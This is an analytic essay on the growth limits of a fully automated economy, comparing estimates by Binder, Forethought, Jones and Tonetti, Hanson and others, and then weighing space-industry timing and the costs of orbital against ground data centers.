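Reserves of cesium and iodine would run out first, at 60 to 70 terawatts on these numbers, which Binder rounds to about 100. Both are used in the thin light-absorbing layer of his panels. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more. Cesium is harder to find, but Binder thinks panels without it should be possible. Tin reserves would run out at around 500 terawatts.

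His table does not support his claim that copper would become a constraint only after panels had covered most of the land. Demand for copper passes the listed reserves at about 1.1 petawatts and the listed resources at about 1.7, when panels cover less than a third of the land. At 6 petawatts the system needs three and a half times the listed resources.

The statement seems more plausible given the copper figures in an earlier part of his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). It puts identified copper at about 2.1 billion tonnes and the total, including undiscovered deposits, at 5 to 6 billion. Panels covering all the land would use nearly all of that total. That includes only the copper in the power system, and the motors, buildings and machines that use the power need copper too. Humanity has mined about 800 million tonnes so far, and nearly all of it is still in use. An economy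 300 times larger that used copper in the same way would need about 240 billion tonnes, roughly 40 times the highest estimate of what exists.

An economy of that size would have to use something else, most obviously aluminum, which makes up about 8% of Earth's crust. An aluminum wire carrying the same current as a copper one is thicker but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminum. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 30% larger, which most industries could accept. Smelting aluminum takes a lot of electricity, about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne, but an economy drawing petawatts would have enough.

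Miners can also turn to poorer ore. The average copper ore contained about 2% metal in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that miners would be working ore of about 0.25% in an economy five times as large as today's and 0.15% in one ten times as large. At 0.15%, each tonne of copper would take about 3.3 times as much mining equipment as it does now. Below roughly 0.1%, copper sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of in separate grains that a plant can sort out, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times more energy. Nodules on the Pacific seabed hold another 230 million tonnes of copper and 270 million of nickel, but nobody mines them commercially and the international rules are unfinished.

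More expensive ore would not slow the economy much before that point. Binder estimates that mining makes up only about 1% of output. In his model, the growth rate of a fully automated economy falls from 0.79 to 0.75 a year if mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc takes 20 times as much equipment.

The faster an economy grows, the smaller the share of its materials that recycling can supply. In Do the Math's *MM #11* (2024), the physicist Tom Murphy disputes the idea that a solar economy only has to mine its materials once, because materials can't be recycled before they are in use. He adds that today's record pace of solar installation is about a tenth of what would be needed to replace worn-out panels if solar supplied all the energy the world uses now. In an economy that doubles every year, scrap from the old stock can supply at most half of the new stock, so mining has to supply the rest.

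Binder's design makes this worse because it saves material by giving every part a life of only one year. If the land were full and recyclers recovered 95% of the copper each year, the remaining 5% would be about 260 million tonnes, more than ten times what the world now mines annually. Longer-lived panels would fix most of this, and an economy that had stopped growing would have good reason to build them.

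Material limits therefore seem to require a series of redesigns, but they don't seem to stop growth before about a petawatt. Growth up to that level would depend on whether engineers could finish each redesign in time. They would have more than a century at 3% annual growth, about six years if energy use doubled every year, and six months if it doubled every month.

### How fast a fully automated economy could grow

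The most plausible row of the table depends on how fast machines can make more machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* has the most detailed estimate of that speed. Binder starts with US government tables showing what each industry buys from every other, such as how much steel goes into a dollar's worth of trucks. Other data show how much equipment each industry holds and how quickly it wears out. Binder assumes that robots and AI do all the work, technology otherwise stays as it was in 2017, and owners reinvest everything.

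The model then solves one equation for about 400 industries at once:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the output of every industry, Ax is what the industries use up in making it, and Dx is what replaces worn-out equipment. Kx is the stock of equipment and buildings they need, so gKx is what they must add to grow at rate g. The largest g that balances the equation is the Von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. For example, in an economy with a single product, if $100 of machines can make $80 of more machines a year after covering inputs and wear, the stock grows at a rate of 0.8 a year and doubles in about ten months.

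*The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the obvious costs one by one. The first column below assumes round-the-clock staffing with normal maintenance stops, and the second assumes that plants never stop. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two.

| Added to the model | Doubling time, with normal stops | Doubling time, with no stops |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and AI chips | 11 months | 7 months |
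| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in building | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

The result barely depends on cheap robots. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000, but if both robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time with normal stops is still about a year and a half before the later adjustments. Consumption makes a bigger difference. Binder argues that competition would keep consumption low, since a country that reinvested everything would produce twice as much after two years as an initially equal rival that reinvested half.

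Energy is the weakest part of the headline figure. According to the same model, oil can't support much more than a doubling of the world's capital stock, and natural gas becomes scarce at eight to ten times today's. Coal would last, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. An economy that ran entirely on solar panels with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45 a year, doubling about every year and a half before accounting for delays or consumption. Binder agrees with a reader that four hours of storage is too little. If delays and consumption cut the solar figure by the same proportion as the others, the doubling time would be a little over three years, and energy use would take nearly 30 years to reach 6 petawatts. With 2017 methods and clean power, Earth might well have room for decades of growth even after full automation.

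The economy would also need time to change what it produces. *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that the United States makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and raw metal, to switch to maximum growth at once. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, up from about 1% now, and construction makes up about 20%, up from 5%. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. If energy use followed that path and then doubled annually, it would reach 6 petawatts in about 12 years, instead of the eight it would take if it doubled annually from the start.

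Better methods would instead speed up growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an automated economy using only techniques that exist or once existed would double every four to eight months. Such an economy could do without offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. It would build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when newer machines will vastly outnumber it within a few years. It might even go back to old methods. A steel mill from 1947 needed fifty workers where a modern one needs five, but it tied up less capital per tonne, so it would be the better investment once robots make labor cheap. Binder is fairly sure about the offices and much less sure about how far engineers could lighten the equipment.

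Construction time limits all such gains. If a unit of equipment makes *a* units of new equipment a year, and each takes *T* years to come into use, the growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = *a* × e^(−*gT*). If *T* is one year and *a* is 1, the economy doubles in about 15 months. Making the equipment ten times as productive shortens the doubling time only to about five months. A faster economy also has to build faster. Binder assumes that AI removes all permit and paperwork delays and matches the quickest construction on record, such as the 168 days Tesla needed for its Shanghai factory.

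Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspect that chip factories would limit growth because they are slow to build, and one suggested that this might start at around the fourth doubling. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that spending more on chip factories early can make up for slow construction. He admits that he hasn't studied the industry in detail and that the tables could hide a bottleneck inside a larger sector. The objection matters because four doublings would raise energy use to only about 290 terawatts, which solar panels could supply from about a twentieth of the land.

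### Doubling in weeks

Binder's faster design covers only energy. It replaces heavy glass panels with a thin plastic film that machines unroll over the ground like farm sheeting, and it includes iron-air batteries and 1,000 kilometers of power lines. He divides the energy needed to make all the parts by the power the system delivers, and finds that it pays back its own energy in about ten days. Including the factories that make it and the time needed to build them, he estimates that the system could double every 16 days. If each step in the supply chain lost up to 12 days to transport and waiting, the four versions he examined would still double in ten days to a month. Even with factories as heavy as today's, he calculates a doubling time of 32 days before such delays.

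Binder calculates energy carefully but makes optimistic assumptions about almost everything else. He assumes unlimited robot labor. Laboratory solar cells of this type, which use perovskite to absorb light, have reached 28% efficiency, but industry has not yet deployed them at scale. A catalyst in the batteries has lasted for hundreds of hours, but the design requires it to last a year. Binder estimates factory build times with the help of an AI model, Claude. He presents the result as a bound on how fast energy supply could grow and doesn't claim that the rest of the economy would keep up.

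Binder's own figures suggest that even free energy would speed up growth only modestly, at least with existing methods. In one version of his model, it would raise the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, shortening the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Matching the bottom row of the first table across a whole economy would require new ways of making nearly everything, including robots and chips, whose long supply chains he finds much harder to analyze.

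Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reaches short doubling times by a different method. In its essay *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the tenfold gain from AI-directed human labor into three parts. Constant expert advice might make workers twice as productive, better management might make firms three times as productive, and the number of manual workers might double as office jobs disappear. Davidson and Hadshar chose the figures by comparing average workers and firms with the best ones, and say they are less confident than usual in their methods and conclusions.

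Two estimates of the first doubling time in the robot stage both come out at about a year. One divides the value of US manufacturing's equipment by the sector's annual output, which gives two years, and then shortens that to allow for better management by AI. The other calculates how long a $100,000 humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost, which gives five months, and then adds time for building new factories. By comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

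Growth then speeds up as robots become cheaper to make. In most industries, costs halve after total production has doubled between one and ten times, and Davidson and Hadshar use three doublings as their middle case. Suppose robots start out doubling every year and costs halve after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and all 8.4 doublings needed to cover the land take about five years. They think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, but they warn that if some other kind of equipment improves more slowly than robots, it could hold back the rest. The chip objection to Binder is an example of this.

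### Economists who expect much less

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, expect growth to speed up far more gradually. They treat the economy as a large number of tasks, all necessary, so abundance in some can't fully make up for scarcity in others. A simple case of their formula is Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + ...), where Y is total output and each numbered Y is the output of one task. If ten tasks each produce 10 units, total output is 1. If machines then make nine of the tasks unlimited, total output rises only to 10, because people still do the tenth task and produce 10 units of it. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit total output in this way "weak links."

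They find support for this in American history. Since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks much faster than people have at theirs, by at least 3 percentage points a year. But most of the productivity gain came from giving machines new tasks. They calculate that productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two cases for future growth. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Energy use growing at that rate would need about 235 years to reach 6 petawatts. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links, the few tasks still holding back output, disappear. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks industries had automated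 in each year, a step they call "heroic."

Other economists who worry about bottlenecks expect even less growth in the near term. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade, and a reply that raises the figure to 0.7. They also cite Benjamin Jones, who argued in 2025 that bottlenecks could limit growth even if AI automated research and development. Binder objects that estimates like Acemoglu's effectively assume AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. That is a serious weakness by late 2026, but it doesn't affect the argument about weak links.

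Economists do not generally deny that full automation would have dramatic effects. Trammell and Korinek find that it would raise growth dramatically across the models they study, even if machines did nothing to improve technology. Binder concludes that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen. This is mostly right, but it leaves open how likely full automation is, which can't be estimated from a table of what industries bought from each other in 2017. Grilo (2026) similarly complains in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about its likelihood.

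Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect AI to bring very fast growth, but with a late start. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), they warned against high confidence in growth above 30% a year, partly because such predictions apply models far outside the conditions in which they have been observed to work. Patel interviewed them for the podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), after they had founded a company that aims to automate all work. Erdil expected AI to be able to do every remote job by about 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner. Both thought the economy could then double roughly every year. On that schedule, Earth has plenty of room for growth until the 2050s, and space expansion could stay slow for the next two decades but speed up in the two decades after AGI.

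They think that critics who mention bottlenecks should say which tasks they mean, what share of the economy those tasks make up, and how badly a shortage would hurt. They also point out that if AI automated office work first, software engineers could move into physical work, which would raise output even if physical work remained the bottleneck. They consider regulation the strongest objection, and Erdil thinks a 10 to 20% chance that it prevents explosive growth is reasonable.

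Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose work had been automated could help with what remained. He expects AI to master those last tasks by then. The 20-fold figure assumes that the freed workers are able and willing to do the remaining jobs, which is more plausible for loading trucks than for repairing chip-making machines.

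Even so, a 20-fold expansion is much less than Earth can hold. If energy use rose in step with production, it would reach 360 terawatts, which solar panels on 6% of the land could supply. Covering all the land with panels would take a more than 300-fold expansion, which by the same arithmetic would be possible only if people did no more than about one task in 300. As long as people must do several percent of the work of making and running machines, a shortage of workers would stop growth well before a shortage of land did.

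## Returns on space projects when Earth's economy grows fast

When the economy grows fast, waiting for returns is less worthwhile, and space projects involve a lot of waiting. The economist Robin Hanson, among others, concludes that people would lose interest in space while the growth lasted. Fast growth could also favor moving industry into space early, because an economy that doubled every year with machines doing all the work would fill Earth in less than a decade.

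### What a slow project has to earn

Suppose capital on Earth doubles every D years, and a space project pays out once, after T years. A dollar invested in factories on Earth would grow to 2^(T/D) dollars in that time, so the project has to return at least 2^(T/D) times its cost to match it. At 3% growth, capital takes about 23 years to double, and a five-year project has to return only 1.16 times its cost. If capital doubles every year, the same project has to return 32 times its cost.

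| Growth of capital on Earth | One-year project | Five-year project | Ten-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| 10% a year | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 30% a year | 1.3 | 3.7 | 14 |
| Doubling every year | 2 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Doubling every month | 4,096 | about 10¹⁸ | about 10³⁶ |

The same arithmetic applies to dams, tunnels and nuclear power stations. Space projects do worse than most because an asteroid mine, for example, would need years of design, travel and setup before it sold anything.

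Strictly, D should measure the return on capital, which can be much higher than the economy's growth rate. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson argues that people's impatience determines the rate of return when growth is slow. When growth is fast, there are more good projects than the world has the wealth to fund, so a space project has to beat very good alternatives.

Full automation could keep the return on capital high however many machines people built. Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, finds that after AGI, output becomes proportional to computing power and labor, and grows as people add computers. The simplest model of this kind is Y = AK, where Y is output, K is capital and A is a constant. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay from the American think tank FAI, traces several forecasts of explosive growth to this model. If A is 1 and nothing wears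 out, each dollar of capital produces a dollar of output a year, however much capital there already is. If owners reinvest half of that output, the economy grows by 50% a year, and an extra dollar of investment still earns 100% a year.

Binder estimates that an automated economy would double every 14 months if owners reinvested everything, and every 26 months if people consumed part of the output. Even in the slower economy, investors could earn the 14-month rate on Earth, so they should demand that a five-year space project return about 20 times its cost. Keeping pace with that economy's growth would take a return of only about five times the cost.

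The multiple also rises if growth speeds up, as Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* predicts will happen once AI can do both mental and physical work. In the middle case of *The industrial explosion*, robots get cheaper to make as their numbers grow. A five-year project begun at the start of that scenario would have to return about 256 times its cost, compared with 32 times if the economy doubled every year.

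Physical industry could not reach the largest multiples in the table. Earth's energy ceiling of about 6 petawatts is 8.4 doublings above today's use, so capital on Earth could grow only about 340-fold unless it produced more output per unit of energy. A very slow space project therefore has to return more than about 340 times its investment, which is a lot but far less than 10³⁶.

The ceiling on Earth's economy also means that a high hurdle can't last long. At 3% annual growth, the economy would take nearly two centuries to reach the ceiling, but the hurdle is so low that it hardly discourages anyone. If the economy doubled every month, the hurdle would be enormous, but the economy would reach the ceiling after eight months. The argument best supports slow expansion at growth rates between these two. At 30% a year, the economy would take about 22 years to reach the ceiling, and for much of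 that time a ten-year project would have to return 14 times its cost.

### Hanson's economy of emulated minds

Hanson applied the argument to space in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a world in which computers run copies of human brains, called emulations or "ems," and factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. He estimates that the economy would double every few weeks, based on how long factories now take to produce their own mass in goods and on the long history of growth. In a talk about the book, Hanson puts the doubling time at about a quarter of a million years for foragers, a thousand years for farmers and 15 years for industry. A similar jump would bring it down to about a month, and he expects that pace to last only a year or two before something else changes.

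If a trip to Mars takes a year and the economy doubles every month, he says, "the opportunity cost is just ridiculous." A dollar tied up in the voyage could have become $4,096 at home. For this reason, he expects much less interest in slow, distant projects during this period, and he expects people to build less durable equipment on Earth.

Hanson's second reason is that ems would think very fast. A typical em would run at about a thousand times human speed, so a year's voyage would feel like a thousand years. This seems less important, because an em could switch itself off for the trip. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper about civilizations that hibernate, similarly argues that experienced time, not calendar time, matters to someone who pauses. But money left on Earth would keep growing while the em slept, so the financial reason remains.

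The economist Bryan Caplan objected on the blog Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim for which Hanson lacks extraordinary evidence. The objection is fair, because three eras are very few from which to predict a fourth, as Hanson acknowledges in the book. Energy is another constraint. If energy use doubled with the economy, twelve doublings would raise it to about 74 petawatts, well above Shulman's limit of 20. A year of monthly doubling would therefore require most of the increase to come from using energy more efficiently. Hanson expects computers to need much less energy than a brain does for the same thinking, which might be enough for an economy made up largely of software but not for one that makes a lot of steel.

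If Caplan is right and growth is slower, space projects have a lower return to beat, but for longer. Hanson's argument, if right, rules out space projects for only a year or two. The notes to Economic Rockstar's interview *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* describe his view as a delay until the rapid expansion is over. He doesn't try to predict what would happen afterwards.

Hanson has long doubted that people would hurry into space even without such growth. In a comment that Econlib (2008) quoted, he argued that people would settle Antarctica and the oceans long before space, because those places are less harsh and have plenty of sunlight and materials.

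### Earth first, then the solar system

Shulman made a similar argument in 2018, while asking whether sending probes to other stars could ever be a good investment. He thought that closed ecosystems, self-sufficient factories, and robots that copy themselves and build solar cells would all make space easier to settle, but that people could use each of them more profitably on Earth first. Anyone worried about human extinction could also build a shelter in Antarctica or under the sea for much less than a colony would cost. Space would become more attractive as energy use approached Earth's limits.

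He expected a robotic economy with plenty of untapped resources to push interest rates up enormously, with capital doubling in months or perhaps weeks. He thought the economy would quickly approach the limits of the solar system, and that rates would then fall. Once Earth is full, new factories there earn little, but nobody will lend money at 3% if they can buy a share in a seed in space that doubles every year. Interest rates would stay high until the seed and its descendants ran short of room too.

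Nearby space projects would become attractive well before the most distant ones, because fast growth on Earth reduces the present value of later returns. At a 3% interest rate, a dollar that arrives in 50 years is worth about 22 cents today, and at 10% it is worth less than a cent. If capital doubles every year, it is worth about a thousandth of a trillionth of a dollar. Shulman calculated that a probe traveling at a tenth of the speed of light could repay its energy cost at today's interest rates, given some way to send valuable things home. During a boom, the probe could not repay that cost.

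After the boom, interest rates would depend mostly on how patient investors were and how safe they thought their property was. Someone who faces a 2% annual wealth tax, for instance, has to discount the future by at least 2% a year. Shulman thought people or AIs with very long lives might accept low returns and gradually come to own more of the world than impatient investors.

### A model with two places

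In a simple model for estimating the delay, Earth's industry doubles every year for 8.4 years and then stops at its ceiling. A seed then begins work off Earth with a millionth as much industry, or about 6 gigawatts of power, which is twice the useful power of the first solar panels in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury. The seed needs about 20 doublings to match Earth, so if it also doubles every year, the whole process takes about 28 years in total. If both double every month, it takes about 28 months.

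More generally, the seed matches Earth at time

t = a + d × log₂(1/s)

where a is the date it starts work, d is its doubling time and s is its starting size as a share of Earth's ceiling. The table gives the number of years from now if the seed starts when Earth stops growing, after 8.4 years.

| Seed's starting size | Doubles every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
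| A thousandth (6 terawatts) | 13 | 18 | 28 | 58 |
| A millionth (6 gigawatts) | 18 | 28 | 48 | 108 |
| A billionth (6 megawatts) | 23 | 38 | 68 | 158 |

A seed that starts at 6 gigawatts and doubles every five years takes about a century to catch up with Earth, which would satisfy most supporters of the slow view. A seed that doubles every six months catches up in 18 years, and Earth's own growth accounts for nearly half of that time. If the seed arrives ten years later, each of these times increases by ten years.

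The model assumes Earth's growth is steady, but if robots get cheaper with experience, everything happens sooner. In the middle case of *The industrial explosion*, Earth fills up in about five years, and its machines are doubling every three months by the end. A seed made of those machines would need another five years to double 20 times, for a total of ten. The seed probably wouldn't speed up much on its own, because for most of that time it would add almost nothing to the experience Earth's factories already had.

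Some estimates of d predate the current AI boom. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) models a robotic industry that starts on the Moon. It projects that the industry would grow from a million times the size of the US economy to a billion times in a decade, which is about one doubling a year.

Any industry would find it hard to double twenty times in a row. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) calculates that growth of 10% a year would turn a $300 billion space economy into one worth $4,200 trillion within a century, but gives China as a reason to doubt that such growth would last. China's economy grew at almost 10% a year for three decades, doubling only about four times, and then slowed to about 6.5%. It slowed partly because it was catching up with richer countries and had fewer spare workers. A robot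 seed would not need workers, but it could face other shortages.

A reader of *The industrial explosion* suggested that the energy needed to make solar panels sets a minimum doubling time for any factory that runs on them. If so, a seed might have the advantage, because a panel in constant sunlight near Earth receives nearly seven times as much energy as one at a sunny site on the ground, and would generate the energy used to make it much sooner. This helps only if energy limits the seed's growth. Hanson gives a reason to expect other limits in *The Economics of Science Fiction*, where he argues that people became rich through a worldwide division of labor and won't soon give it up. A seed would lack most of that division of labor.

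### Sending a seed early or late

The hurdle formula applies to a project that pays once and ends, but a seed keeps growing. Suppose an investor sends a seed with 18 megawatts of power today, a millionth of humanity's current energy use. If it and Earth's industry both double every year, the seed has about 6 gigawatts after 8.4 years. An investor who keeps the same money on Earth can afford a 6-gigawatt seed by then. Travel and setup cause the same loss of growth whether the seed leaves now or later. As long as the two places grow at the same rate, the hurdle gives an investor who eventually wants to own industry in space no reason to wait.

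Travel time reduces returns much less for the Moon than for Mars. The Moon is about three days away, and capital that doubles every year grows only 0.6% in that time. Even if capital doubles every month, it grows about 7%, compared with the 4,096-fold growth lost in Hanson's example.

The price of delivery sets a project back more than travel time does. According to *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), every tonne that lands on the Moon requires about four tonnes in low Earth orbit. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* gives expected launch prices of $1,500 to $2,400 per kilogram. Landing a 60-kilogram humanoid robot that costs $100,000 would then cost roughly another $360,000 to $580,000, not counting the lander. The same money would put only a fifth to a seventh as many robots on the Moon as on Earth,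 which sets the seed back by two or three doublings. This loss is substantial, but it happens only once and would shrink as launch got cheaper.

Waiting makes more sense if the seed grows slowly. If it doubles every two years, the 18-megawatt seed reaches only about 330 megawatts by the time Earth fills up, and the investor who waited can then send one 18 times larger than that. This supports the argument, made in a reply to the forum post *Solar system colonisation might not be driven by economics*, that later colonists would easily overtake anyone who left before Earth became crowded. Another reply pointed out that early expansion might pay the large fixed costs, allowing profitable expansion to start much sooner.

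*Why wait?* (2026), a paper on timing decisions in biology, economics and machine learning, derives a general rule that one should act when the reward's growth rate equals the discount rate. Here, the investor should keep money on Earth as long as it grows faster there than it would in a seed. The switch would come before Earth is full, because growth would slow as good sites ran out. If Earth's growth rate fell in proportion to the room left, a seed that took twice as long to double as Earth's industry did at the start would become the better investment when Earth was half full, and one that took five times as long would become better when Earth was four-fifths full. A falling seed price would be a further reason to wait.

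But investors can't buy a working seed until someone has developed one. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* recommends building up lunar industry gradually, partly because the technology then matures where it has to operate. If that takes five years of trials and nobody starts until Earth is full, off-world industry that could double every year loses five doublings. A well-prepared economy would start the trials in about year three, when the hurdle rate is still high. The trials would be a poor investment by themselves, but avoiding the delay would be worth far more than they cost.

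### Who would pay during the boom

A small seed would be a trivial expense for a very large economy. When capital doubles every year, a seed costing a millionth of the total takes about 45 seconds' worth of new investment, or a little over five minutes' worth if delivery multiplies the cost by seven. The hurdle rate makes space a bad use of the average dollar, but one determined government or billionaire could fund a seed.

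Even the initial steps would not cost much by today's standards. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* estimates that landing 12 to 42 tonnes on the Moon could start a self-supporting industry. This would require launching up to 168 tonnes to low Earth orbit, about 6% of what the world launched in 2025. The paper puts the cost, including a crewed outpost, at less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station. These figures are optimistic, and nobody has designed the starting equipment in detail. But even if they were ten times too low, a government could afford the project after the economy had doubled a few times. Governments' space budgets now total €119 billion a year. If they kept pace with an economy 340 times larger, they would reach about €40 trillion a year.

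High discount rates also filter out impatient actors. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* suggests that impatient civilizations may never attempt the longest projects, leaving only patient ones to act on the largest scales. The same could happen among investors within one economy. If the owners of 99.9% of wealth refuse to wait, the rest still own a thousand times the price of a seed that costs a millionth of total wealth. People have also often paid for exploration without expecting a market return. A reply to *Solar system colonisation might not be driven by economics* estimates that Polynesian islanders spent a few percent of their local economy on exploratory vessels, a far larger share than a seed would need.

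Some owners may also think that income on Earth is the wrong benchmark for a seed. Over 28 years, a dollar on Earth grows about 340-fold and then has no room left to grow. A seed that doubled every 3.3 years would do as well and would still be growing at the end. The rest of the solar system gets so much more sunlight than Earth that even a tiny share of it could eventually be worth more than everything on Earth. This favors leaving early if the first arrivals can keep what they reach, but not if latecomers can get the same share by bringing more capital. Which of these holds depends more on law and rivalry than on interest rates.

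### How suddenly the share could change

In the two-place model with annual doublings, off-world industry stays below 1% of the total until about year 22, then reaches half in year 28 and 99% in year 35. For two decades, nearly all economic value would come from Earth, as the slow view predicts, and Earth's industry would not be growing for much of the second decade. The change from 1% to 99% takes about 13 doublings whatever their length, so it takes just over a year with monthly doublings and about 66 years with five-year doublings.

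The change could also begin sooner than in the model. When Earth's economy stops growing, owners of capital will have huge savings and few good places to invest them, so they might send far more than a millionth of their capital to space. If they could send a hundredth, the seed would match Earth's economy in less than seven doublings.

Launch capacity would probably prevent investors from starting with a large industrial seed on the Moon. If a seed needed 10 kilograms of machinery per kilowatt, which is optimistic for a whole industry, a 6-gigawatt seed would weigh 60,000 tonnes. Landing it on the Moon would take 240,000 tonnes in low Earth orbit. That is about a quarter of the 900,000 tonnes or so that the world's rocket fleet could launch each year if it had grown as much as the rest of the economy. The same fleet would need more than 2,000 years to launch a seed worth a hundredth of Earth's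 industry. Investors who wanted a faster start would have to build the rockets in advance, while their money could still double every year on Earth.

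## Computing in orbit compared with computing on the ground

There is little reason to build thousands of rockets in advance just to send an industrial seed to the Moon, but orbital data centers might provide one. They would need a vast amount of launch capacity and, unlike an asteroid mine, would sell something that people on Earth already buy in huge quantities. They are also the best available test of the claim that investments in space earn poor returns, because the same chips can do the same work in orbit or on the ground. The comparison depends on the cost of powering, cooling, housing and repairing those chips.

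### How an orbital data center works

The main attraction of computing in orbit is sunlight. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit travels along the line between day and night, so it almost never enters Earth's shadow. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. A solar-powered data center on the ground also needs batteries for nights and cloudy weeks, and these make up 69% of the cost in Forethought's estimate for a ground supply that uses no fossil fuel.

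Heat is harder to remove in orbit, where it can leave only as infrared light, than on the ground, where fans or pumped water carry it away. A flat panel that radiates from both sides gives off 2εσT⁴ watts per square meter, where T is its temperature in kelvin, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and ε measures how well the surface radiates. After subtracting the heat the panel absorbs from the Sun and Earth, Forethought calculates 633 watts per square meter at 20°C and 866 at 40°C. At 40°C, a gigawatt of computing would need about 1.2 square kilometers of radiator, roughly a seventh of the area of the solar panels powering it. Hotter radiators would be smaller, but today's chips slow down at about 83°C, which limits the coolant to perhaps 40–60°C.

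Satellites would exchange data by laser. Commercial laser links now carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometers, far too little for training a leading AI model, in which thousands of chips must combine their results after every step. To get faster links, Google plans to fly the satellites close together. Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* describes clusters of 81 satellites within a one-kilometer radius, and Forethought thinks links of 1 to 2 terabits per second may be possible at such distances. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, suits satellites much better because each request is independent.

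The link to the ground also limits what a satellite can do. Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) that a one-megawatt satellite with one 200-gigabit link could exchange about 15 gigabytes with the ground for each kilowatt-hour of computing. A million words of text take up about 6 megabytes, so a chatbot would fit easily within that limit, but a job that constantly reads from storage on Earth might not.

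Nobody can repair computers in orbit. Forethought cites a Meta cluster of 16,384 chips that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. On the ground, a technician replaces the broken part, but a chip that fails in orbit stays broken, and its share of the solar panels and radiators goes to waste.

Radiation seems manageable in low orbits. When Google put one of its chips in a proton beam, memory errors first appeared at 2.7 times the dose Forethought expects over five years at 550 kilometers, and nothing failed permanently at 20 times the five-year dose. But at 800 to 1,000 kilometers, even shielded chips might receive enough radiation within one or two years for memory errors to begin. SpaceX's license covers altitudes from 500 to 1,002 kilometers, and Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, points out that the company's plan puts nearly all the satellites above 600. Chips in the highest orbits may need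 thicker shielding or earlier replacement than most cost estimates allow for.

### What a gigawatt costs in each place

Forethought estimated the cost of building and running one gigawatt of computing for five years in six scenarios.

| Scenario | Five-year cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | 37.6 |
| Ground, off the grid, solar with full battery backup | 42.5 |
| Ground, off the grid, solar with gas backup | 36.8 |
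| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | 48.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram, somewhat lighter servers | 35.0 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram, much lighter servers | 30.3 |

Launch now costs about $1,500 per kilogram, so every orbital scenario depends on a large fall in price. Forethought puts parity at around $100.

Chips and other computing hardware cost $25.6 billion in all six scenarios, which is 68% of the grid-connected total. Moving to orbit could reduce only the remaining $12 billion, so even if power, cooling and buildings were free, an orbital data center would save at most about a third. The cheapest orbital scenario saves 19%. The $100 scenario saves 7%, which is too little to outweigh much uncertainty about satellites of a kind nobody has yet built at scale.

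Power becomes competitive first. Forethought estimates that Starlink-like panels capable of supplying one kilowatt continuously for five years would cost $1,198 and weigh 17.56 kilograms. The cost of power in orbit is therefore

$1,198 + 17.56 × (launch cost per kilogram)

On the ground, solar panels with batteries and a backup gas turbine cost $5,590 per kilowatt. Orbital power would cost the same at a launch cost of $250. At today's launch cost of $1,500, it costs about $27,500 per kilowatt, nearly five times as much.

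Launch prices would have to fall further for orbital data centers to match ground ones on total cost than on power alone, because a satellite also has to carry its servers, radiators and frame. Satellites also wear out sooner. Forethought spreads the cost of ground buildings and power equipment over 20 years, but the cost of satellites over only five.

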